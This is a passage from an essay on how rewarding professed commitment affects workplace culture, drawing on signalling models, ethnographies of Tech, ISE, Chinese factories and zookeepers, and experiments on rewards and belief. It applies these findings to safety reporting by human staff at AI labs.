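In their 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole looked at what observers infer about the person who does the good deed. She may act because she cares about the cause, because she wants the reward, or because she wants people to think well of her. Observers see only the act, and a larger reward makes greed a likelier explanation of it. In the simplest version, where caring about the cause and caring about money are unrelated, the weight that observers put on the act as evidence of public spirit is

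1 / (1 + *y*²*s*²)

where *y* is the size of the reward and *s* is how much people vary in their desire for money, compared with how much they vary in public spirit. If *s* is 1, the weight is 1 with no reward, one half with a reward of 1, and one fifth with a reward of 2. Someone who reports a fault at a lab that pays nothing for it shows her colleagues that she cares. At a lab that pays well for it, she mostly shows that she can read the bonus policy.

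The reward still attracts people in the ordinary way, so its total effect could be positive or negative. Bénabou and Tirole showed that good deeds become rarer over some range of rewards if people care enough about their reputation for public spirit, or about not looking greedy. Large enough rewards then make good deeds more common again. If people care little about how they look, rewards increase good deeds. Experiments are needed to find out how often crowding out happens in practice.

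Replacing money with praise doesn't fully avoid the problem. If people differ in how much they care about their image, the more publicly an organisation honours good deeds, the more observers suspect that people do them to be seen. In one version of the model, once publicity is high, the benefit grows only with the cube root of publicity, so eight times the publicity doubles the benefit. A monthly award for a safety champion would probably do some good the first few times.

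The same mathematics applies when people judge themselves. They forget why they did things more easily than what they did, and may infer their values from their past actions. An engineer who has reported faults for years without payment can conclude that she cares about safety. After some years of bonuses she may no longer be sure, which comes close to a loss of internalised commitment. A manager who only counts reports would not see this change.

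### What would follow if a lab dropped the reward

The models predict different effects when a lab stops rating its staff on commitment. If Prendergast is right, staff will disagree with their managers more and may work less hard. In the 2003 model of Bénabou and Tirole, staff could remain less willing to do the work than they were before the reward, because they remember what it implied about the work. In their 2006 model, willingness could recover, because unpaid acts once again show that a person cares. Besley and Ghatak's model implies little change among staff who needed no bonus. In Kuran's model, professed support could fall slightly or collapse, depending on thresholds that nobody can observe beforehand.

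Further calculation can't show which of these outcomes to expect, because the example assumes the dissent rates of 20% and 40%, and whether real managers take a warning as a sign of commitment or of disloyalty depends on the workplace. Most of the models also divide people into fixed types, although years inside a company may change what a person believes. In Morris's model, the decision maker wants to know the truth and is worse off without it, which may not be true of a lab head who has promised investors a launch date.

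## Ethnographies of workplaces that demand belief

To find out how managers in a real workplace treat a warning, a researcher has to be there when somebody gives one. Ethnographers try to be there by spending months or years at a workplace, sitting in on meetings, reading internal documents, eating lunch with the staff and interviewing the same people more than once. Their main advantage over a questionnaire is that they see how one person behaves in front of different audiences. An engineer may praise the mission to a vice-president in the morning and make fun of it at lunch. Kelman created such a difference on purpose by varying who could see his students' answers, while an ethnographer has to wait for it to happen.

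Grugulis and colleagues surveyed staff at the British software consultancy and also observed and interviewed them. In the survey, 89% of staff called themselves fully committed and 95% said their colleagues were. One would expect this gap if everybody displays a little more commitment than they feel, but it is too small to support that conclusion. Through observation and interviews, the researchers learned that the weekends away, pub nights and fancy-dress outings were voluntary only in name. The company held them in employees' own time, often invited their families, and expected people to want to come and to enjoy themselves. The survey answers may still have been honest, but someone who read only the survey would not know that the company treated enthusiasm as part of the job.

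Observation is weak evidence about causes. One researcher can usually study only one or two workplaces, often chosen because they are unusual. There is rarely a similar firm without the culture to compare them with, so nobody can say whether the staff would have worked just as hard, or kept just as quiet, anyway. The findings also depend heavily on how the observer interprets ambiguous behaviour. A sarcastic remark about the company could be dissent, or it could be an attempt to please a visitor who seems to enjoy sarcasm. The studies below come from offices, factories and zoos because no ethnographer seems to have published comparable fieldwork from a leading AI lab. The nearest substitute is memoirs by lab staff.

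### Kunda's engineers

*Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006; first edition 1992) describes the workplace most like an AI lab, the engineering division of a large American high-tech corporation. Kunda calls the company Tech, and readers generally take it to be the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. He spent about a year there in the mid-1980s, attending meetings and workshops, interviewing engineers and managers, and collecting what the company wrote about itself.

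Academics disagreed about companies like Tech. *Engineering Culture*, a short 1995 article in which Kunda looked back on his book, describes two camps. One repeated management's claim that the culture drove employees to peak performance and personal fulfilment. The other saw the culture as a tyrannical attempt to shape people's minds and hearts. Kunda's own account is critical of management, but his engineers are too knowing to fit either story.

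According to Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast episode about the book, Tech grew very quickly from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands, and management tried to teach the newcomers the hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company that it credited for Tech's early success. Management used carefully staged messages from leaders, internal publications and trained culture experts. New engineers attended workshops about the culture and could read academic studies of it that the company circulated. One manager told Kunda that giving engineers orders didn't work. He preferred to work through the culture, so that people would have the religion without knowing how they had got it.

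The official guidance was vague about conduct but much more exact about feelings. Engineers were supposed to take initiative and "do what's right", which rules out very little. They were also supposed to find the work fun, feel that their project belonged to them and care about the company's success. An engineer can't prove she has done what's right as she can prove she has filed a report, so she has to show it through effort, tone and hours. A lab that tells its staff to "take safety seriously" without saying what that involves puts them in much the same position.

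Kunda paid particular attention to what he called presentational rituals, gatherings at which people talked about the company in approved terms while others watched how they did it. They ranged from speeches by senior managers to training workshops and ordinary team meetings. At a big speech, an engineer could sit at the back and say nothing. Team meetings were harder because competition between projects was fierce, and she had to win the argument for hers while speaking the language of the culture, in front of people whose opinion of her affected what she would work on next.

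People did step out of these roles. They joked before meetings, muttered asides and compared notes in the breaks, then returned to the official tone when business resumed. If somebody challenged the official view in earnest, colleagues as well as managers responded. Colleagues would tease the critic, reinterpret the remark as something milder, or press the person to be constructive. The engineers who did this might be critics themselves on another day.

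Kunda described the engineers' attitudes using the sociologist Erving Goffman's terms "role embracement", which means throwing oneself into the part the organisation gives, and "role distance", which means showing that one is more than that part. Most of the engineers did both. They would explain the culture with the detachment of an anthropologist, or dismiss a speech as a song and dance, and then work through the weekend on a project they cared about. The sociologist Richard Scott, quoted by the publisher of Kunda's book, concluded from it that cultural pressures affect employees "even though they are often aware that they are being manipulated".

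This makes it harder to judge people's commitment by watching them when they think nobody is looking. At Tech, what people said in private could contradict what they did in private. Someone who heard only the lunchtime jokes would have concluded that the official enthusiasm was a facade, yet the same people worked on Sundays. A lab's leaders might similarly mistake a sarcastic safety researcher for an uncommitted one. If Kunda's account is right, jokes are poor evidence of either commitment or its absence, and it would be better to look at what people do with a test result that nobody else has seen.

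Management aimed the culture mainly at engineers and managers. The company controlled secretaries and temporary workers largely through pay and supervision, and made little effort to win their commitment. At meetings, others often acted as though these workers weren't there. Kunda was not studying safety and does not say whether they noticed faults that the engineers missed. But AI companies also rely on contractors, for example to label data or test models, and some contractors may see a model misbehave before any researcher does. If people at a lab are listened to because they talk fluently about the mission, a contractor on a three-month assignment starts at a disadvantage.

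Commitment could also harm people. Engineers at Tech talked about burnout constantly. It was embarrassing because it meant a person had failed to cope, but it also carried some honour because only someone who had given a great deal could burn out. Some who had burned out told Kunda that they had learned to hold part of themselves back. The economist Michael Piore, also quoted by the publisher, mentions that people suffered when they became overcommitted or overstepped the limits of their autonomy, often without meaning to. People who care a lot about a danger are probably more likely than most to exhaust themselves over it, and a lab that admires exhaustion may lose their attention when it most needs it.

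Tech prided itself on openness, and it seems to have been open by the standards of large companies. Engineers could bluntly criticise a design or a manager's plan. But in Kunda's account, when someone criticised the culture itself, managers could welcome this as further evidence of openness and leave the culture unchanged. The same could easily happen at an AI lab. Staff might argue fiercely about which safety test is better and correctly feel that their lab tolerates dissent. If someone said that the mission had become an excuse for racing, however, a friendly reception would not show that anyone intended to act on the criticism.

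Kunda's evidence applies to AI labs better than most, because he studied well-paid technical staff at a company with high ideals. But Tech mostly rewarded devotion to the company itself, through standing among peers and access to good projects, and nobody there had to judge whether a product might cause a catastrophe. Kunda also didn't study a second firm where managers left the culture alone, and competitive project work might have produced the long hours and guarded speech even without culture experts.

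### Barker's teams

At Tech, managers set the expectations, though colleagues helped to enforce them. In *Tightening the Iron Cage*, James Barker (1993) studied a small American circuit-board maker he called ISE Communications, where managers had largely stepped back. The company reorganised its shop floor into self-managing teams in 1988. Barker began his research there in 1990 and spent about two years observing how the teams learned to run themselves. His title alludes to Max Weber's image of modern people confined by rational rules. Advocates of self-management had hoped that teams would free workers from this confinement.

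The workers started with a vision statement from management and discussed what it meant for them. They came to agree, for example, that a team was responsible for getting its orders out on time, so members should stay late when an order was behind, even though nobody had told them to. They felt that these agreements expressed their own values, which in a real sense was true.

Then the company grew and hired people who had taken no part in those conversations. The existing members presented the values to them as things a good team member does. Many of the newcomers were temporary workers who needed the team's approval to get a permanent job, so their future colleagues could directly reward them for showing the right attitude. Over time the expectations became explicit rules about matters such as attendance, and team members kept track of who broke them. One worker told Barker that he used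 to be able to relax when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him.

Barker concluded that the teams controlled their members more powerfully than the old supervisors had. Workers can resent a supervisor's rule and evade it with a fairly clear conscience, but it is harder for them to evade a rule that their friends derived from values they have endorsed themselves, and harder to complain about anyone if they try.

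This kind of peer pressure could improve safety at an AI lab. If a team really believes that nobody should sign off on a model with unexplained test results, its members may enforce this more strictly than any manager could, including late at night and in small matters that no audit would catch. But they would enforce the team's other values too, and at ISE one of the central values was delivering on time. An engineer who delays a launch over a few odd test runs makes extra work for colleagues who have already stayed late for a month, and peer pressure would probably work against her even if everyone on the team were sincerely worried about AI risk.

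Barker's findings also suggest that scrapping the "mission" box on a lab's appraisal form wouldn't remove the pressure to conform. Teammates could go on judging one another, and might do so more if they felt the standard was now theirs to protect.

*Stretching the Iron Cage*, by contrast, gives a detailed ethnographic account of how informal, routine resistance at work can limit an organisation's control. Its title is a response to the literature on tightening cages, but the difference may have as much to do with the workplaces as with the theories. Barker's workers had made the rules themselves and depended on one another's effort every day, so quietly ignoring those rules would have been especially hard.

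### Chinese factories that promoted people for political attitude

Chinese state factories under Mao, and for some years afterwards, are the closest well-documented case of an employer promoting people for professed belief. Workers there had to convince the Communist Party that they shared its values, much as new workers at ISE had to convince their team. In *Communist Neo-Traditionalism*, Walder (1988, first published 1986) reconstructed how authority worked in these factories from official Chinese sources and intensive interviews in Hong Kong with dozens of people who had worked in them. He could not observe the factories himself, as Kunda observed Tech. His informants had also left the mainland, and may have had a lower opinion of the system than the workers who stayed.

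Superiors judged workers partly on their *biaoxian*, roughly what a person shows of himself through his conduct. It covered both diligence and political attitude. A worker could display the right attitude by speaking well in political study meetings, volunteering, helping the shop's leaders or criticising colleagues when a campaign required it. Nobody could measure any of this, but the impression it left on the shop's leaders could affect a worker's raises, housing, promotion and chances of joining the Party.

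In principle, the Party openly favoured people who were loyal to its cause. Walder called this principled particularism because officials treated individuals differently, but according to a principle. He was interested in how the principle changed in practice. A worker's boss usually judged the worker's devotion to the cause. The boss could see very little of what the worker believed, but he could easily see how helpful the worker was to him. Over time, loyalty to the cause became hard to distinguish from loyalty to the boss, which workers offered in return for favours. One reviewer of Walder's book described "overlapping instrumental and personal ties" embedded in ideology.

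The system divided the workforce. A minority became activists, who spoke up in meetings, supported the leaders and got most of the rewards. Some were believers and some were careerists, and their colleagues could not reliably tell which. Other workers tended to resent the activists and to be careful in front of them, since an activist might report what they said. The majority protected themselves by attending the meetings, saying what was required and otherwise keeping their opinions to themselves. Even a sincere activist therefore had trouble persuading anyone, because someone who wanted a better flat would show the same enthusiasm. The earlier signalling examples predict this problem, but they leave out the hostility between colleagues.

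Walder's evidence suggests that the rewards weakened real belief, or at least did not build it. During the last decade of Mao's rule, the government froze most wages and abolished many bonuses, and factories relied more on political appeals. Walder argued that this attempt at moral revival failed. Work discipline declined, and personal connections came to matter more. But frozen wages would lower morale in any factory, so we can't attribute the decline to the political appeals alone.

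Only some of this carries over to a firm that people can leave. Chinese factory workers could rarely change jobs, and they depended on the factory for housing, medical care and much else. Saying the wrong thing could bring political punishment, which is coercive power in Etzioni's sense. Most workers had not chosen the cause in any meaningful way. An AI researcher who thinks the mission has become a performance can resign and usually find well-paid work within weeks, and many researchers joined because they already cared about the subject. Walder describes workers keeping quiet out of fear for their livelihood and worse, which should be much rarer at a lab.

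Loyalty to a cause can drift towards loyalty to a boss without a police state. The drift needs only a vague standard, a scarce reward and a superior who decides who has met the standard. All three could be present in an annual appraisal that rates staff on commitment to the mission. A manager who has to give one "outstanding" for mission commitment will naturally think of the person who helped her through a difficult launch, and may not think of the person who tried to stop it. Leaving a lab can also be harder than it looks. Some employees have unvested shares or a visa tied to the job, and some believe that no other company can do as much about the danger. Someone with all of these reasons to stay is still much freer to leave than a worker in a Chinese factory, but somewhat less free than their outside offers would suggest.

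*Transfigured Community*, a review essay in *The China Quarterly*, called Walder's book the boldest and most influential to propose a new way of understanding power in China, but noted that its evidence came from state industry. Applying his findings to a software company calls for the same caution.

### Whether it matters that staff are cynical

Kunda and Walder both describe people who say the right things with some inner reservation. Researchers who all dislike corporate culture programmes disagree considerably about how worrying this is.

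The management writers who promoted such programmes in the 1980s, above all Tom Peters and Robert Waterman in *In Search of Excellence*, argued that strong shared values let a company give its employees more freedom, because people who have absorbed the values will use their discretion as the company would wish. Employees who did not accept the values had to leave; as Peters and Waterman put it, "you either buy into their norms or you get out". Willmott (1993) attacked their argument in *Strength is ignorance; slavery is freedom*, which takes its title from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and draws on the novel's idea of "doublethink", the ability to hold two contradictory ideas and forget that they conflict. Willmott saw an example in a company that promises its employees autonomy and then decides which values they may act on.

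Ten years later, Willmott (2003) explained in *Renewing Strength* that his main objection to the programmes was ethical, and that he would have objected even if they worked. Following Weber, he thought that people become autonomous by struggling with competing values and deciding which to live by, and that a company that screens out every value but its own deprives them of that choice. Employees who accept the company's values wholeheartedly will also police themselves, through the anxiety, shame and guilt they feel when they fall short.

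Willmott was not writing about safety, but his argument applies to it fairly directly. To judge that a lab has become reckless, an employee needs some standard that didn't come from the lab. If all she has heard for five years, from colleagues she respects, is that the world is safer when this lab leads, she may find it hard to object to a doubtful release, because the only language she has for thinking about danger already contains the case for releasing. However, plenty of people outside the labs also worry about AI risk and argue about it, so it is not a value that management made up, as "quality" and "flexibility" more or less were in the programmes Willmott attacked. Staff who keep friends and intellectual loyalties outside the company have another standard by which to judge the lab, and the lab may have reason to welcome that.

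Willmott also thought that the programmes often failed. Employees bring other loyalties to work, and may find an effort to strengthen the culture manipulative. Those who don't oppose it openly may respond with "cynical, calculative compliance". Managers' own actions sometimes provoke this response. Grugulis and colleagues review several cases, including that of the British bank TSB, which launched a programme to create an achievement-oriented culture and shortly afterwards announced some 5,000 redundancies.

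Critics complained that Willmott made employees sound too easy to indoctrinate. Fleming (2013), in *Down with Big Brother!*, partly agreed, but noted that Willmott had said from the start that he would use little empirical data. Fleming also saw resistance implied throughout the article, since a company has no need to suppress values that nobody holds. *Beyond Power and Resistance*, an earlier review of the field, recounts how other researchers, led by Paul Thompson and Stephen Ackroyd in 1995, looked for resistance where earlier scholars had not, and found it in jokes, foot-dragging, scepticism and cynicism. On this view, cynicism among staff is a good sign because it means they are still thinking for themselves.

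Fleming and Spicer (2003), in *Working at a Cynical Distance*, distinguished this view from the common managerial view that cynicism is a psychological defect to correct. They then raised the possibility that cynicism sustains compliance, because employees who feel they have kept their independence can go on doing everything the company asks. An employee who believes she has seen through the culture has little reason to resist it in practice. If a company's power lies in what employees do, their cynicism doesn't weaken it. A cynic may even perform better than a believer, since the culture's contradictions don't trouble her.

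The engineer with the form, from the earlier example, calls the release process "safety theatre" in a private chat, and her friends on the evaluation team send back laughing faces. Then she signs the form. The joke may have made it easier to sign by reassuring her that she isn't someone who is easily fooled. Everyone on the team now knows that the tests were thin, but the joke doesn't count as voice, because nobody who could delay the launch has learned this.

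Some fieldwork fits this account. In *Role Distancing and the Persistence of Long Work Hours*, Lupu, Ruiz-Castro and Leca (2020) studied auditors and lawyers in firms whose ideal professional works very long hours. Many complied, and some came to distance themselves from the role, but the long hours persisted. Kunda's engineers, who worked Sunday shifts, are similar. None of this proves that cynicism *causes* people to carry on. They may carry on for the salary and be cynical because they dislike doing so.

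Fleming later suggested that the dispute was becoming dated, because many large companies no longer depend on their employees' belief. That seems less true of AI labs, where managers often can't check the work. Fleming and Spicer were concerned with power, and for their purposes a cynic who runs the required tests is as useful to the company as a believer. The two can differ a good deal in their effect on safety, because a believer might also run a test that nobody asked for. A policy that makes staff more cynical without changing the commitment they profess could therefore do harm that no manager would see in the output.

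### Zookeepers with a calling

In the cases so far, the strongest believers tended to be the ones who worked late, enforced the rules and supported the boss. Zookeepers are the main counterexample. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers about what their work meant to them, then tested the resulting ideas in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping* reports 23 interviews, all at one Midwestern zoo, and 982 survey respondents. The survey gets around one weakness of ethnography by letting the researchers check at many zoos what they thought they had heard at one.

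Zookeeping is dirty, repetitive and badly paid, yet Longreads reports that people volunteer for years and move across the country to get a job in it. Keepers earn an average of $24,640 a year, and 82% have a college degree, according to Knowt's notes. Keepers repeatedly told the interviewers that they were meant to do this work. Bunderson and Thompson compared this feeling to the Protestant reformers' idea of a calling as a duty to use one's gifts, and contrasted it with the modern idea of a calling as a job one finds fulfilling.

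In the survey, keepers with a stronger sense of calling identified more with their occupation and found their work more meaningful. They were also more willing to give up pay, personal time and comfort for it, and more likely to see it as a moral duty. They held their zoo to a higher standard too, which is the most important result for safety culture. Bunderson and Thompson listed "vigilance" among the demands of a calling in an earlier abstract, which Improbable Research reprinted in *The Dialectic of the Calling of the Zookeeper* (2013).

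Thompson told BYU News, in *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, that employees with a calling "may become a thorn in management's side" because they look at the organisation through a moral lens and feel outrage where others would feel disappointment. This is strong evidence against the idea that deep commitment makes people docile. It is also close to what a lab should hope for when it hires people who care about safety, which is staff who will put up with a lot of tedious work and still tell the leadership that it is failing.

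The comparison is limited because the keepers were devoted to animals and zookeeping but not especially to the zoo as an employer, so they could judge the zoo by a separate standard. An AI researcher whose calling is to prevent disasters can judge a lab in the same way. A researcher whose calling is to help a particular lab win may be just as passionate and have no independent standard to hold the lab to. An interviewer who asks applicants how much the company's mission means to them could hire either researcher, and the one who wants the lab to win might well give the warmer answer.

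Keepers also had few chances of promotion, so they had little to gain by faking devotion. Bunderson and Thompson found a persistent negative relationship between calling and salary. Thompson suggested that managers might pay keepers with a calling less because they know these keepers won't quit. Keepers with a calling may also accept jobs at poorer zoos, or badly paid keepers may come to describe the work as a calling to make sense of staying. Whatever the explanation, the keepers' commitment went with low pay, which is not true of commitment at a leading AI lab.

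Keepers who hold their zoos to a higher standard don't necessarily report problems to someone who can act on them. The survey measured what keepers expected of their zoos, but did not track whether they raised specific faults or what happened when they did. People who can't imagine doing any other work have a reason to stay quiet, and according to Knowt's notes, keepers sometimes tolerated exploitative conditions because of their commitment. Keepers might accept poor treatment for themselves but not for the animals, though the survey can't show how often they did.

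BYU News reports that people with a calling were also less flexible about change and became more critical of co-workers when problems arose. A manager might easily score this as poor teamwork in an appraisal, and at a company like ISE the rest of the team would probably have agreed.

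## Experiments on reward, mission and belief

Zookeepers with a strong calling tended to earn less, but a survey can't show whether low pay had kept other people away. An experimenter can randomly choose who is offered money, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the money. But experiments often lack realism. Many of those below lasted an hour or two and used students whose careers weren't at stake, though some took place in real jobs.

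### Whether saying something makes people believe it

The most hopeful argument for rewarding professed commitment is that people may come to believe what they say. An engineer who joins a lab for the salary and spends three years talking about safety might end up caring about it. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the classic test of whether people who are paid to say something come to believe it, and whether the size of the payment matters.

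The participants were 71 male students from an introductory psychology course at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then another half-hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come. He offered them either $1 or $20, a large sum for a student in the 1950s, to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks had been enjoyable and exciting. A control group received no offer and said nothing to anyone. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been from −5 to +5, supposedly as part of a separate survey for the department.

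The control group gave an average rating of −0.45. Students paid $20 to praise the tasks gave −0.05, which was not reliably different from the control group, while those paid $1 gave +1.35. The gap between the two paid groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that don't fit together. A student knows that the pegs were dull and that he has just called them exciting. He can easily explain this to himself if he was paid $20, but a dollar is hardly reason enough, so he decides that the pegs weren't so bad. On this theory, the reward that changes the most minds is the smallest one that still gets people to speak. A promotion at a leading AI lab is worth far more than that, so a sceptic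 who talks about the mission to get one would know why he was doing it and would stay a sceptic.

Festinger and Carlsmith had good evidence against one rival explanation, that the students paid $1 had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know what each student had been paid found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more enthusiastic.

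But each group had only 20 students after the experimenters discarded the data of 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five of the 11 had become suspicious, three refused to be hired, two told the waiting student that they were being paid to say the task was fun, and one asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. Several of them wouldn't go along with the lie, so the averages mostly describe students who would. A lab could be misled in the same way if staff who refuse to recite the mission leave, because the reward would then seem to have persuaded those who remain.

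Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the reward. In theory, the two work alike, because someone who freely chose to speak, like someone who spoke for a dollar, has no good excuse for what they said. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this version up to then in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. They based the study on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants, which had produced an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

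Most of the students learned that their university was considering higher tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse to take part, had them sign a form saying so, and then gave them five minutes to write arguments for the increase. A second group had the same writing task, but the experimenter just told them to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone then rated the increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had also rated it a week or more earlier, which let the researchers measure change directly.

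| What students wrote | How free they felt to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

In the comparison that dissonance researchers cared about most, students reminded that they could refuse were no more favourable to the policy afterwards than students whom the experimenter had told to begin (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations), although the reminder had clearly made them feel freer. Students who argued for the policy did end up more favourable to it than students who wrote about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations, or 0.31 when measured as change from the earlier rating.

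Saying something can shift what people believe, but not by much. The students who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them, at 2.6 on a nine-point scale. They gave their ratings minutes after writing, when their arguments were still fresh, and nobody asked them again later.

Vaidis and colleagues didn't vary the size of a reward, so they haven't refuted Festinger and Carlsmith, but their study makes the older result harder to trust because the same theory predicted both effects. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) went further in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, criticising the wider literature for small samples and a lack of open data and methods. The claim that a large reward prevents people from coming to believe what they say now seems too poorly supported to base a pay policy on, although the opposite claim has no better support.

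It is also unclear why the essays worked. Students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts, but those who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy. Perhaps the students found some of their own arguments convincing, as Kelman would have expected. This would fit two experiments from the 1950s by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith describe. People who had to improvise a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared one.

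If people persuade themselves by inventing arguments, a lab should consider which arguments it asks staff to write. Reciting the mission statement would do little to strengthen their belief in it. Writing three paragraphs for an appraisal form on why the mission matters might strengthen it a bit more. Writing the case for releasing a model might likewise make staff more convinced of that case. The engineer with the odd test runs could lose some of her doubts by drafting a memo on why the tests were adequate. A lab could make better use of the effect by having her write the strongest case against release. No experiment above tested such a memo, and the effect would probably be small in either direction.

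These experiments asked people to argue for something they opposed, but most people at a safety-minded lab presumably agree with its mission already. Vaidis and colleagues avoided a control group that argued for its own side, because arguing for a view you already hold may strengthen it. So if committed staff are rewarded for professing the mission, the more likely result is that they become more certain. This is good if they are certain that the danger is real, but less good if they are certain that their lab is handling it.

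### Whether rewards weaken a person's own motive

Rewards could also crowd out a commitment that people already had, and psychologists have tested this in well over a hundred experiments.

In a typical experiment, people work on interesting puzzles, and some participants are rewarded for it. The experimenter then makes an excuse to leave the room, and someone secretly times how long each person continues with the puzzles when magazines are also available and rewards are no longer offered. This "free-choice" measure is useful here because it combines two signs of internalization, acting on a motive while apparently unobserved and after the reward has ended.

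Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Intrinsic motivation means wanting to do something for its own sake. Rewards for working on a task reduced free-choice activity (how much people did the task when they didn't have to) by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise and other positive feedback increased it by 0.33. Self-reported interest in the task fell much less, by 0.15 with rewards for working on it and 0.17 with rewards for finishing it. A lab that used a staff survey to check for damage might therefore miss most of it.

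Judy Cameron and David Pierce did not accept this picture. In 1994 they had pooled much of the same literature and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci, Ryan and Koestner accused their critics of dropping or failing to defend many earlier claims, and of confusing two different ideas of control in a new analysis. They did concede to another group of commentators that meta-analysis has real pitfalls. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

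The two sides partly agreed. Cameron and colleagues found that rewards increased people's motivation for dull tasks, and that praise helped with interesting ones. But they also found that tangible rewards harmed motivation for interesting tasks when the rewards were promised beforehand and only loosely related to how well people did. A bonus for "living the mission" comes close to that description, because it is money, staff know about it in advance, and someone can earn it without testing a model any better. If Cameron and colleagues are right, a lab could avoid most of the problem by tying the money to good work or replacing it with sincere thanks.

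There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply fully to a job. Someone who has volunteered to do puzzles doesn't expect payment, so an offer of money is surprising and may change how the puzzles seem. An employee expects a salary and usually a raise. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation More Smoke Than Fire* (2013), which is sceptical of those effects, sets out the competing theories. Under two of them, general interest theory and self-determination theory, which Deci himself helped to develop, a reward can strengthen intrinsic motivation in some conditions.

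A reward could weaken employees' motivation but still improve their work, and employers care about both. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) examined this in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people, and added earlier estimates of the effect of financial incentives. They calculated how strongly motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is held constant. The results are standardised weights, where 0 means no relationship.

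Incentives were associated with more work (a weight of 0.33) but only slightly with better work (0.06). Intrinsic motivation had a weight of 0.24 for quantity and 0.35 for quality.

A manager can count the tests a team runs or the incident reports it files, and could probably raise either number by paying for it. But safety also depends heavily on the quality of the work, such as whether someone notices that three runs out of four hundred look strange and spends an afternoon finding out why. Paying the engineer's team for more tests might have helped a little, but somebody would still have had to take the odd runs seriously.

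Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well where incentives depended directly on performance (a correlation of 0.30) than where the link was indirect (0.45), a pattern they compared to crowding out. The 0.45 figure comes from only eight samples that varied widely, so the difference may not be reliable. Most of the data are correlations, which don't show whether motivated people do better work or people who do good work come to enjoy it. The huge total number of people is also slightly misleading, since a single study supplied 110,991 of them.

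Economics experiments don't make a strong case that money improves performance, though economists might object that psychologists underrate it. Irsova and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of economics experiments on financial incentives and performance, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The average effect was weak even in laboratory experiments, where it was still detectable.

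This research is hard to apply here because it concerns activities people enjoy, such as puzzles. Someone who cares about AI risk may find safety audits very boring and do them anyway because she thinks they prevent harm. Her motive is closer to Kelman's internalization than to intrinsic motivation, so the free-choice experiments provide little evidence on whether a bonus would weaken it. A bonus could reduce her enjoyment of the work without changing her estimate of the danger.

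### Mission and pay in real jobs

Experiments in which people work for a cause are a better guide to motives like hers. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, asked students for their political preferences some weeks before hiring them to do simple clerical work for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. They assigned the students to the campaigns at random, so some worked for the candidate they favoured and others for his opponent. Students who matched their campaign produced 72% more than those who didn't. Pay for output mainly affected the mismatched students.

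Both results agree well with Besley and Ghatak's model. But Carpenter and Gong learned the students' preferences long before the job, when the students, unlike applicants in a culture interview, had no reason to lie.

*Personalities and public sector performance* (2015) found that doctors in Punjab, Pakistan, who scored higher on personality tests and on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service came to work more often and falsified inspection reports less. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hire for values, because it means that what people say about their motives can predict whether they cheat on a safety-related record. But the study didn't assign personalities at random, so something else about these doctors could explain their honesty. The questionnaire might also stop predicting behavior once doctors knew that promotion depended on their answers.

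The best evidence on combining mission and pay also comes from Pakistan. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, run with the government, on community health workers, whose core duty is to visit households every month. Some workers received training meant to strengthen their commitment to the health service's mission. They made more visits and did better at several other tasks, both during the visits and outside them, and the health of children in their communities improved. The improvement in children's health is important because it doesn't depend on the workers' own account of their effort.

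A 2023 version of Khan's paper also described groups who received performance pay. Across 710 communities, health workers received the mission training, a financial incentive for home visits, or both. Pay increased only home visits, while the mission training also improved tasks that carried no financial incentive. An early draft, *Organizational Mission, Financial Rewards and Performance of Bureaucrats*, estimated that the mission training raised the likelihood that workers performed their duties by five percentage points, a useful but modest gain.

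Workers who received both treatments increased their home visits less than workers who received only the money, but they seem to have moved some of their effort to tasks that the bonus didn't cover. Judged by visits alone, the result supports Etzioni's view that ideals and pay neutralise each other. Whether the shift in effort counts as interference depends on how much the other tasks matter. At an AI lab, tasks outside the bonus could matter more than any it covers, because nobody can list in advance everything a careful engineer ought to notice.

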